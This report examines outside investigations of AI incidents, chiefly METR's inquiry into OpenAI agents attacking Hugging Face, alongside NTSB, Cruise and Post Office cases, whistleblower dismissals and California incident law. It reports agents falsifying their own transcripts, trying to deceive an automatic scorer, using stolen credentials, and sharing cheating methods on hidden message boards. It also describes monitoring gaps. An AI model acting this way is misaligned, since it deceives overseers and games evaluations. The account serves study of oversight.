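The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day of the planned visit. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

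On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of records, but offered to continue with the existing ones if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI preferred the second option because collecting everything would take much longer. It invited them back on August 5 and 6 to ask how staff had put the data together.

The investigators then estimated how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but OpenAI repeated the search with about 300 and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

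OpenAI responded by collecting about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could check, and invited the investigators back again for August 15 and 16. Together with the earlier transcripts, and allowing for overlap, the set contained about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 99 to an agent in the set. If the set had covered only 95 percent of messages, they would have had about a 4 percent chance of tracing at least 99. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates the data captured a little over 90 percent of activity on the board.

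The extra data changed the findings. On the last visit, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsifications. If the investigators had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and they would not have known how small that share was.

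This is good evidence that an invited investigator can obtain more than an operator first offers. It helped that the investigators could prove the gap with a number OpenAI could check. OpenAI also deserves some credit for repeating the test and inviting them back. But the investigators had no power to insist on either, and they could measure the gap only because OpenAI had already given them the message board.

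### What a full investigation would need

METR had described a more ambitious kind of investigation in its blog post. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by their agents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The table compares the access METR listed with the access OpenAI allowed.

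| Access needed for a full investigation | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for July 7–13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
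| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

The investigators got good access to transcripts and fairly good access to interviews, but they couldn't run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the model would do the same thing again. OpenAI could have arranged a supervised experiment on an isolated computer.

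Without the training data, the investigators could describe what the agents did but not find out where the tendency came from. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to cooperate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why so many had joined in. Following up this lead was outside the investigation's scope.

The choice of dates also mattered. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and another researcher, Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the public internet for signs of agents misbehaving. They found more than 15,000 edits to a German website for programmers, made by agents that had been using it since May to share ways of cheating on tasks. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, OpenAI had known about this for weeks without disclosing it. The researchers had no inside access and identified the agents partly from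 account names and traffic from Microsoft's cloud service, which many other companies also use.

OpenAI had disclosed the general problem at a security conference on August 5, when it said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. Several of its researchers told METR the same. But the German case fell outside the agreed dates, so the three investigators inside OpenAI could not have assessed it even if someone there had mentioned it. Two people using a search engine added it to the public record. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew about the website while the investigators were on its premises.

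### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four occasions before publication. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed information about how it had trained and used the main model. Its comments led the investigators to make corrections and change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

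The investigators say they would have used the report's opening statement about redactions to warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap. This safeguard relies on the investigators' judgment of what was important, and outsiders cannot check that judgment.

The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They added that they still "stand by our substantive claims and conclusions."

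The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem, since a factory could hire someone else the next year. METR had no fee to lose, and it was partly concerned that the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting investigators at all. But it faced similar pressure, because few companies want to invite back an investigator who embarrassed them. In October, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had dealt with METR, and the two sides dispute the reasons.

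There is no sign that the investigators reported anything false, and they volunteered the admission. The practical effect of what they admitted is hard to judge because it concerns wording and emphasis, which strongly influence how journalists and legislators understand a long technical report. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The investigators could have reduced this doubt by listing the changes they made at OpenAI's suggestion, if OpenAI had allowed it.

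### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size, and that an investigation shouldn't count as independent if the company chooses the dates and can delete passages. Some accused OpenAI of getting the publicity value of outside scrutiny without much of the risk. The critics mostly blamed the company, not the investigators, who had disclosed the terms that the criticism relies on.

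Another objection is that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. METR reports that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was supposed to be examining. In one case it summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. The investigators found no instance of the model lying to them, but they doubted that they would have noticed.

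More time would have helped with this problem, because the investigators could have checked more of the work by hand. Keeping the evidence would also have helped. They wrote part of the report after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer look at a transcript if a question came up about it. The report says they were unable to confirm how several incidents ended.

The best argument for the investigation is that it gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. That motive is more worrying, and OpenAI let the investigators publish the finding. The investigators also arrived while the company's own inquiry was under way, when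 its staff remembered events clearly and could still collect missing data.

Forlini quotes METR as calling the exercise "an excellent precedent". It is a good one in some respects, including the outside access to unredacted reasoning and the willingness to extend the visit. But another company could copy only the less generous parts, for example by offering two days, a selected set of transcripts and a right to redact, and point out that METR had accepted similar terms. The investigators' measurements of their own data would then be the most useful part of the precedent, because they give later investigators something specific to ask for.

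METR's later work provides some evidence about changes in conduct, which the August investigation was not designed to produce. In October 2026 METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found gaps. OpenAI then extended the monitoring and, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR had not checked the fixes. OpenAI had been improving its monitoring since the attack, so it might have found some of the gaps anyway. Still, the fixes came soon after specific findings, so this is a fairly good example of an invited outsider constraining an operator. But OpenAI also had its own strong interest in learning where its monitoring failed, and it may be less receptive to a finding that it should not release a product.

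### Officials with subpoenas

Public officials could demand evidence that METR had to request. They began in early August, when 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). This simple step was valuable because investigators cannot obtain files that the company has deleted.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, telling the company that Americans "deserve to know the details" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour was detected, according to Stanciuc (2026, *A Republican senator is now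 investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). That criticism concerns the company's own conduct, which METR had agreed not to examine.

California followed with a subpoena at the start of October. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* connects it to a series of incidents, so the state was not limited to the dates OpenAI had chosen for METR. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, adds that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly preparing to step up an inquiry into several AI developers. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena by November. California and Delaware have extra influence because their attorneys general set the conditions for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

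These officials have power that METR lacked, but most attorney general offices employ few people who could interpret 1,300 transcripts of AI agents. The officials also investigate to decide whether someone broke the law, and may keep what they learn confidential unless they bring a case. METR published within a month of starting work, while a state investigation can easily take years and end in a settlement that reveals little about the technical causes.

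In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal investigator, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR.

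Their proposal gives companies some protection. Only clearly defined events would trigger an investigation, each investigation would cover only the incident in question, and the law would shield certain confidential information. Limiting investigations to a single incident could recreate one of METR's problems, since the German website suggests that the July attack was part of a longer series. The NTSB deals with this by examining earlier accidents and near misses when they bear on the cause of the accident it is investigating.

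### The NTSB, Uber and Tesla

The NTSB has already investigated accidents involving automated systems without needing an invitation. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police soon released a video from the car in which Herzberg seems to emerge from the dark at the last moment. Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault.

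However, data from the car showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB gave the immediate cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been watching a television show on a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

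Uber cooperated with the NTSB. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its software, kept the factory braking switched on and put a second employee in each car. The NTSB published its final report almost a year later, so the report's recommendations did not cause those changes. The investigation may have encouraged them, but Uber had also lost permission to test in Arizona and was under great public pressure. The NTSB more clearly succeeded in replacing a misleading video with an accurate account of the crash.

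Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla joined the investigation as a party, and the NTSB needed its help to decode the car's data. The company then publicly blamed Huang, releasing details including that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB forbids parties to release such information without its approval. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation, though Tesla said it had already decided to leave.

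Tesla argued that the rule would have kept safety information from the public for more than a year. This argument has some force, since the final report took almost two years. The NTSB replied that incomplete releases lead people to wrong conclusions, and the Tempe video had just shown how that could happen. In METR's case, by contrast, the operator could decide what the investigator published.

The NTSB could still demand Tesla's data after losing the company's cooperation. It concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier, that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on a phone, and that Tesla's system for checking drivers' attention was ineffective. The NTSB had already asked Tesla and five other carmakers to improve such systems in 2017, after an earlier death. The other five had replied, but Tesla still had not after 881 days.

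The NTSB could obtain evidence from Tesla but could not make the company act on its findings. In December 2023, six years after the NTSB identified the problem, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks on drivers. The recall followed a long investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the regulator that can order recalls.

The NTSB went on to investigate two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's hands-free driving system. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of Waymo, whose driverless taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Cameras on the buses had recorded the taxis, so the school district could document the problem without Waymo's help, much as Hugging Face could document the attack from its own servers.

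### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They planned to play the full video instead of explaining what had happened, but a poor internet connection apparently interrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop, learned about the rest from another agency, and had to ask for the complete video. Cruise insisted that it had shown the department the full video.

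The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both safety and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The regulator imposed these severe constraints within a month. It had received a worse account of the incident than METR did of the attack on Hugging Face, but it could stop Cruise from running its service.

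Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong in Cruise's dealings with regulators. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents, including internal messages. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, was critical even though the company was paying for it. They found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the first meetings with officials, and they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

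The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to deceive. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The lawyers had mostly considered what individuals meant to do in a confused series of meetings, while the prosecutors relied on a written report that omitted the dragging. Even so, the investigators Cruise paid judged its honesty more favorably than the prosecutors did.

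Quinn Emanuel's investigation had one clear advantage over METR's, because it examined Cruise's own behaviour and the lawyers could read employees' messages to each other. An AI company could give investigators the same access after an incident, and would be more likely to do so if, like Cruise, it had already lost permission to operate and needed to regain its regulators' trust.

### The Post Office's working group

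The British Post Office scandal is the best-documented case of critics joining a body that could not get the evidence, though it involved accounting software rather than AI. From 1999 the Post Office required its branches to use Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the people running the branches responsible and prosecuted about 700 of them. Many lost their homes or savings, and some went to prison. They had no access to the records that might have shown the software was wrong.

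Under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. Second Sight's interim report the next year described defects in Horizon and criticised how the Post Office treated people who reported problems. It also said the firm had so far found no evidence of system-wide faults. The Post Office quoted that sentence for years as reassurance, although Second Sight had seen only part of the evidence and had qualified the finding with "so far".

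In 2013 the Post Office set up a mediation scheme for branch operators, with oversight that was generous on paper. An independent chair, the retired appeal judge Anthony Hooper, led a working group that included representatives of the Post Office, the professional investigators Second Sight and the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The Alliance was a campaign group of the company's leading critics, led by Alan Bates, who had lost a branch after disputing Horizon's figures.

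The Post Office still controlled its prosecution files and refused to give Second Sight the complete set, which the firm had requested to see whether the Post Office had charged people without proper evidence. In February 2015 Ian Henderson of Second Sight complained about this to a parliamentary committee while the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, sat beside him. The next month the Post Office closed the working group and ended Second Sight's contract, shortly before the firm issued its last general report.

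The Post Office also held documents that the investigators did not know to request. In July 2013 a barrister advising it warned that a Fujitsu engineer, who had given expert evidence in prosecutions, had failed to disclose known bugs. In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte told it of ways Fujitsu staff might alter branch records, but the Post Office continued to deny in public that this was possible. Both documents would have greatly changed the working group's discussions.

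The campaigners on the working group remained critical. Bates criticised the scheme while taking part in it, and after it closed he led 555 claimants in a lawsuit against the Post Office. The scheme may still have hurt the claimants by delaying the lawsuit while they waited to see whether mediation would work. Some had already waited more than ten years, and several died before the courts cleared their names.

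The claimants who sued the Post Office got much of the evidence that the working group could not. The court ordered the Post Office to disclose documents, including Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted providing. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the early version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but the legal and funding costs of the lawsuit took most of that, leaving the claimants about £12 million.

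A public inquiry under another retired judge, Wyn Williams, began in 2020 without the legal power to compel witnesses or documents. Many victims refused to take part until it had that power, and the government granted it in June 2021, soon after the Court of Appeal had overturned 39 convictions. The Post Office still disclosed some material so late that Williams had to postpone hearings in 2023.

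## What insiders and former members report

People who worked for an operator or sat on one of its oversight bodies can report some of what even a complete set of documents can leave out, such as a threat made in a corridor or an employee's reason for not objecting. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which board minutes would probably not reveal.

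Testimony can also mislead. People who have lost their jobs may see retaliation where there was none, and employees who hold valuable shares have a reason to think well of the company. Satisfied members seldom publish anything. Suppose that 100 people have served on AI councils and 90 of them were satisfied. If five of the unhappy members and three of the satisfied ones speak out, most of the public testimony is negative even though most members were satisfied.

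Confidentiality terms bias the record in the other direction. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, saw the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that were probably worth millions of dollars. After protests in 2024, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these terms. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but warned that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

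### Critics who left OpenAI

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024. In a post summarised by Fortune (2024), he wrote that the company had increasingly limited what its researchers could publish. He also expected to be more persuasive from a nonprofit, because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. He seems to have left on good terms, since Altman had commented on a draft of the post. Brundage went on to lead the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which criticises the confidential terms that developers set for outside assessors and would have been awkward to write while working for one of those developers.

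Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo traced some of the change to November 2023, when the board fired Altman, rehired him within days and lost three members who had focused on safety. Those three had used a formal power that few critics ever get, the power to remove the chief executive.

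Leopold Aschenbrenner's case most resembles the later dismissals. After a hacker breached OpenAI in 2023, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him the following spring. According to Fortune (2024), the company denied any connection with the memo, and The Information reported that the reason was an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*, that he had received an official warning for sending the memo to the board and that the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty. This is one side's account of a personnel dispute, but if the warning was as he described it, the company penalised an employee for informing the board that was supposed to oversee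 it.

More safety leaders left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year; head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke; and two others. Their departures alone are weak evidence of co-optation, because people change jobs for many reasons and executives elsewhere in the company were leaving too.

### The dismissals of October 2026

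On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni had also worked on the incident. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

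The trouble seems to have begun on September 1, when The Information described a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the attack. Some of their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, used disappearing messages.

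#### The researchers' account

All three say the company's reasons were a pretext, and that it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. They deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside it, and deny being the source of the Astra story. They also say that OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation:

- Korbak was told in person that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR", with no examples and nothing in writing. Korbak replied publicly that talking to METR was the job.
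- Balesni was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, and the three say that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang was told that the reason was opening an executive's email. She says that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it never did.

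Koch (2026) adds in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Wang opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

On October 8, the three fired safety researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

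#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

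The company also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The published replies came from the company and this research leader, not from the committee to which the three had addressed their letter.

OpenAI had some reason to worry about secrets, because weeks earlier police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking later what someone disclosed, although people who discuss security often use them as a routine precaution.

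#### What the public does not know

OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes the three mishandled or which rules it believes they broke. It may have a fair reason, since describing a leaked design would spread it further. It is also not known whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule mainly against people it finds troublesome, so that comparison would be the most useful evidence.

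Three days before the dismissals, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns. This supports its statement that staff can object to a product and be heard. But the three complain mostly about the treatment of people who talk to outsiders, and a company could welcome criticism in its own meetings while punishing staff for voicing it to outsiders.

Koch and his co-authors see a contradiction in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could answer that the promise covered agreed channels, not private chats. It would then matter a great deal whether a contact such as Korbak had clear written rules about what to share and how. Without them, a cautious employee would tell an evaluator as little as possible, and the evaluator might never know what it had missed.

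Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They wanted answers by November 13 but, as members of the minority party, could not issue a subpoena.

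The Democrats' letter also includes testimony that may matter more than the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, it says two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar. METR could not have filled the gap, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards.

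The researchers' fear about METR has not come true in its strongest form. Later in October, METR published its findings about gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, though it had done the testing earlier. The researchers' fear of narrower access has more support, because the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November need the company's consent for many conversations with staff. Nobody has shown that the dismissals led to those terms.

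### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Meta offered a role to one of its critics, Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist known for pressing companies to drop their diversity programmes. In August 2024 he found that Meta's chatbot was falsely telling people he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He complained, but the false claims returned, and in April 2025 he sued for defamation, seeking more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

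Starbuck and Meta settled that August. He became an adviser to the company on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI, and they said in a joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" since it began talking to him. They did not disclose the financial terms.

On a favourable reading, Meta treated Starbuck as a company should treat someone it has harmed. He had a real grievance and had found a fault that Meta's staff failed to fix, and the settlement let him press for a broader repair. Most people defamed by a chatbot get nothing like this.

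On a less favourable reading, Meta ended an embarrassing lawsuit and pleased a political movement while giving up little. Two weeks before the settlement, President Trump had signed an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing, which made a well-known conservative adviser useful. Starbuck was not an expert on measuring bias in AI. The injury also had little to do with ideology, since inventing a crime is a factual error that could hurt someone of any politics.

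Starbuck's appointment resembles what Selznick called informal co-optation if he has real influence, and formal co-optation if he has only the title. It is impossible to tell which from the public record, because Meta has published no terms for the role and no list of his recommendations. Meta had announced in early April 2025, weeks before the lawsuit, that its new Llama 4 models were meant to correct a left-leaning bias, which is some evidence against crediting him with a change of direction. He still sued Google that October over similar false statements. His move from suing Meta to issuing a joint statement with it may not be due to the appointment, because people who settle lawsuits usually stop attacking the other side, with or without a job.

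### Interviews and surveys

These disputes are known because newspapers reported them. Interview studies can include people who never speak publicly, but the three best known were published between 2021 and 2023, so they describe the industry before the current generation of AI agents.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted on ethical problems only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs and got no credit for it in performance reviews.

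*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Companies put launch dates ahead of their concerns and rewarded measurable results, but they struggled to quantify ethical improvements. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, so they might have to win a new product manager's trust from scratch. These conditions made raising a concern personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

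In *It's About Power*, Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2023) used 115 survey responses and 21 interviews to study software engineers more broadly. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them, partly because of their employers' incentives and partly because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

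None of the studies used a random sample, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to volunteer. The researchers also heard mostly from those who had raised concerns and seldom from the managers who rejected them, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how often reviewers get their way. They do offer an explanation for critics' silence other than co-optation, in which the organisation wins critics over. Many of these employees remained critical but kept quiet because speaking was dangerous, and outsiders can't tell their silence from that of critics who were won over.

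### Does competition weaken ethical review?

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) offers a general explanation for such experiences. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to describe an internal problem, in which a company has formal ethical review but the review has little effect on decisions. Ethics washing, by contrast, concerns what a company shows to outsiders. In Frimpong's account, competition causes ethics suppression by shortening the time for review, making it harder to take an objection to someone senior, and scattering responsibility among many teams. This can happen even if no executive is hostile to ethics.

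Frimpong examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents, including company policies, journalism and academic work, but used no interviews or internal records. One researcher coded all the material under five headings, such as competitive pressure and whether the reviewers had authority. Frimpong acknowledges these limits and presents the result as a framework for further research.

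The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Companies were included only if they faced strong competition and had a documented controversy over governance or ethics, so all four were certain to have both. Showing that competition weakens review would require comparing them with companies under less competitive pressure, or comparing the same company before and after a rival's launch.

The evidence for the individual companies is uneven:

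- Google dismissed the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in the winter of 2020–21, though it maintained that Gebru had resigned. Both left well before ChatGPT started the race that Frimpong describes. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files outside the company, so there too the stated reason was the handling of information.
- At OpenAI, Frimpong points to the resignations of safety researchers and the leadership crisis of 2023. These show serious conflict over safety, but not which reviews lost force.
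- For Meta, the paper relies partly on a 2018 book about content moderation, which cannot show how the company reviewed its Llama models, first released in 2023.
- Frimpong concedes that conflict at Microsoft is "less visible", yet still treats the company as a sign that mature review systems are at risk. If visible conflict and its absence both support the theory, neither tests it.

The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording from that October, an executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider the cuts, he declined and said the pressures remained the same. Someone who helped make the decision therefore linked the loss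 of a review team directly to competition. However, Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it was investing more in such work overall.

Frimpong's claim is plausible, and the Microsoft recording supports it in one instance, but the paper does not establish a general pattern. A stronger study would count how many launches reviewers inside one company changed or delayed over several years as competition grew.

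### Insiders who changed a product

Microsoft's reviewers also had a clear success. In June 2022 Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, announced that the company would retire features of its face-analysis service that inferred people's emotions, gender and age. She wrote that experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is or how to read one from a face. Existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Crampton was describing her own employer's good conduct, but Microsoft gave up more by withdrawing features that customers already used than Axon did by promising not to sell face recognition that it did not yet have.

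Twitter's machine-learning ethics team supplied evidence for a change that outsiders had demanded. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces, and that October the company promised to rely less on it. The ethics team, led from early 2021 by Rumman Chowdhury, tested the system and found a modest preference for white people over Black people and a larger one for women over men. Twitter stopped using it for most photographs on its phone apps in May 2021, and Chowdhury wrote that cropping was a decision "best made by people". The team did not start the change, but its measurements probably made it harder for Twitter to settle for a small technical fix.

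Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut most of the team within days. The company did not bring the old cropping system back.

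## What the law lets an investigator of AI incidents demand

Employees can describe only what they saw, and some lose their jobs after talking to outsiders. An investigator with a legal right to the operator's records depends on them much less. In December 2026 few laws give anyone that right after an AI incident. Discussion of the subject often runs together three separate duties:

- Reporting: the operator tells a public body that an incident happened.
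- Evidence: the operator keeps its logs, transcripts and models, and hands them over on demand.
- Investigation: someone the operator did not choose examines the incident and decides which questions to ask.

Most of the new law concerns reporting, and an operator can report an incident on time without anyone else ever reading the logs.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

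The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out. It has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
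- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below this threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The attack injured nobody, so it did not meet the first or third part, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth part is more arguable. METR found that the agents had falsified pieces of their transcripts and aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have had to conclude that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and officials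 could reasonably disagree about that.

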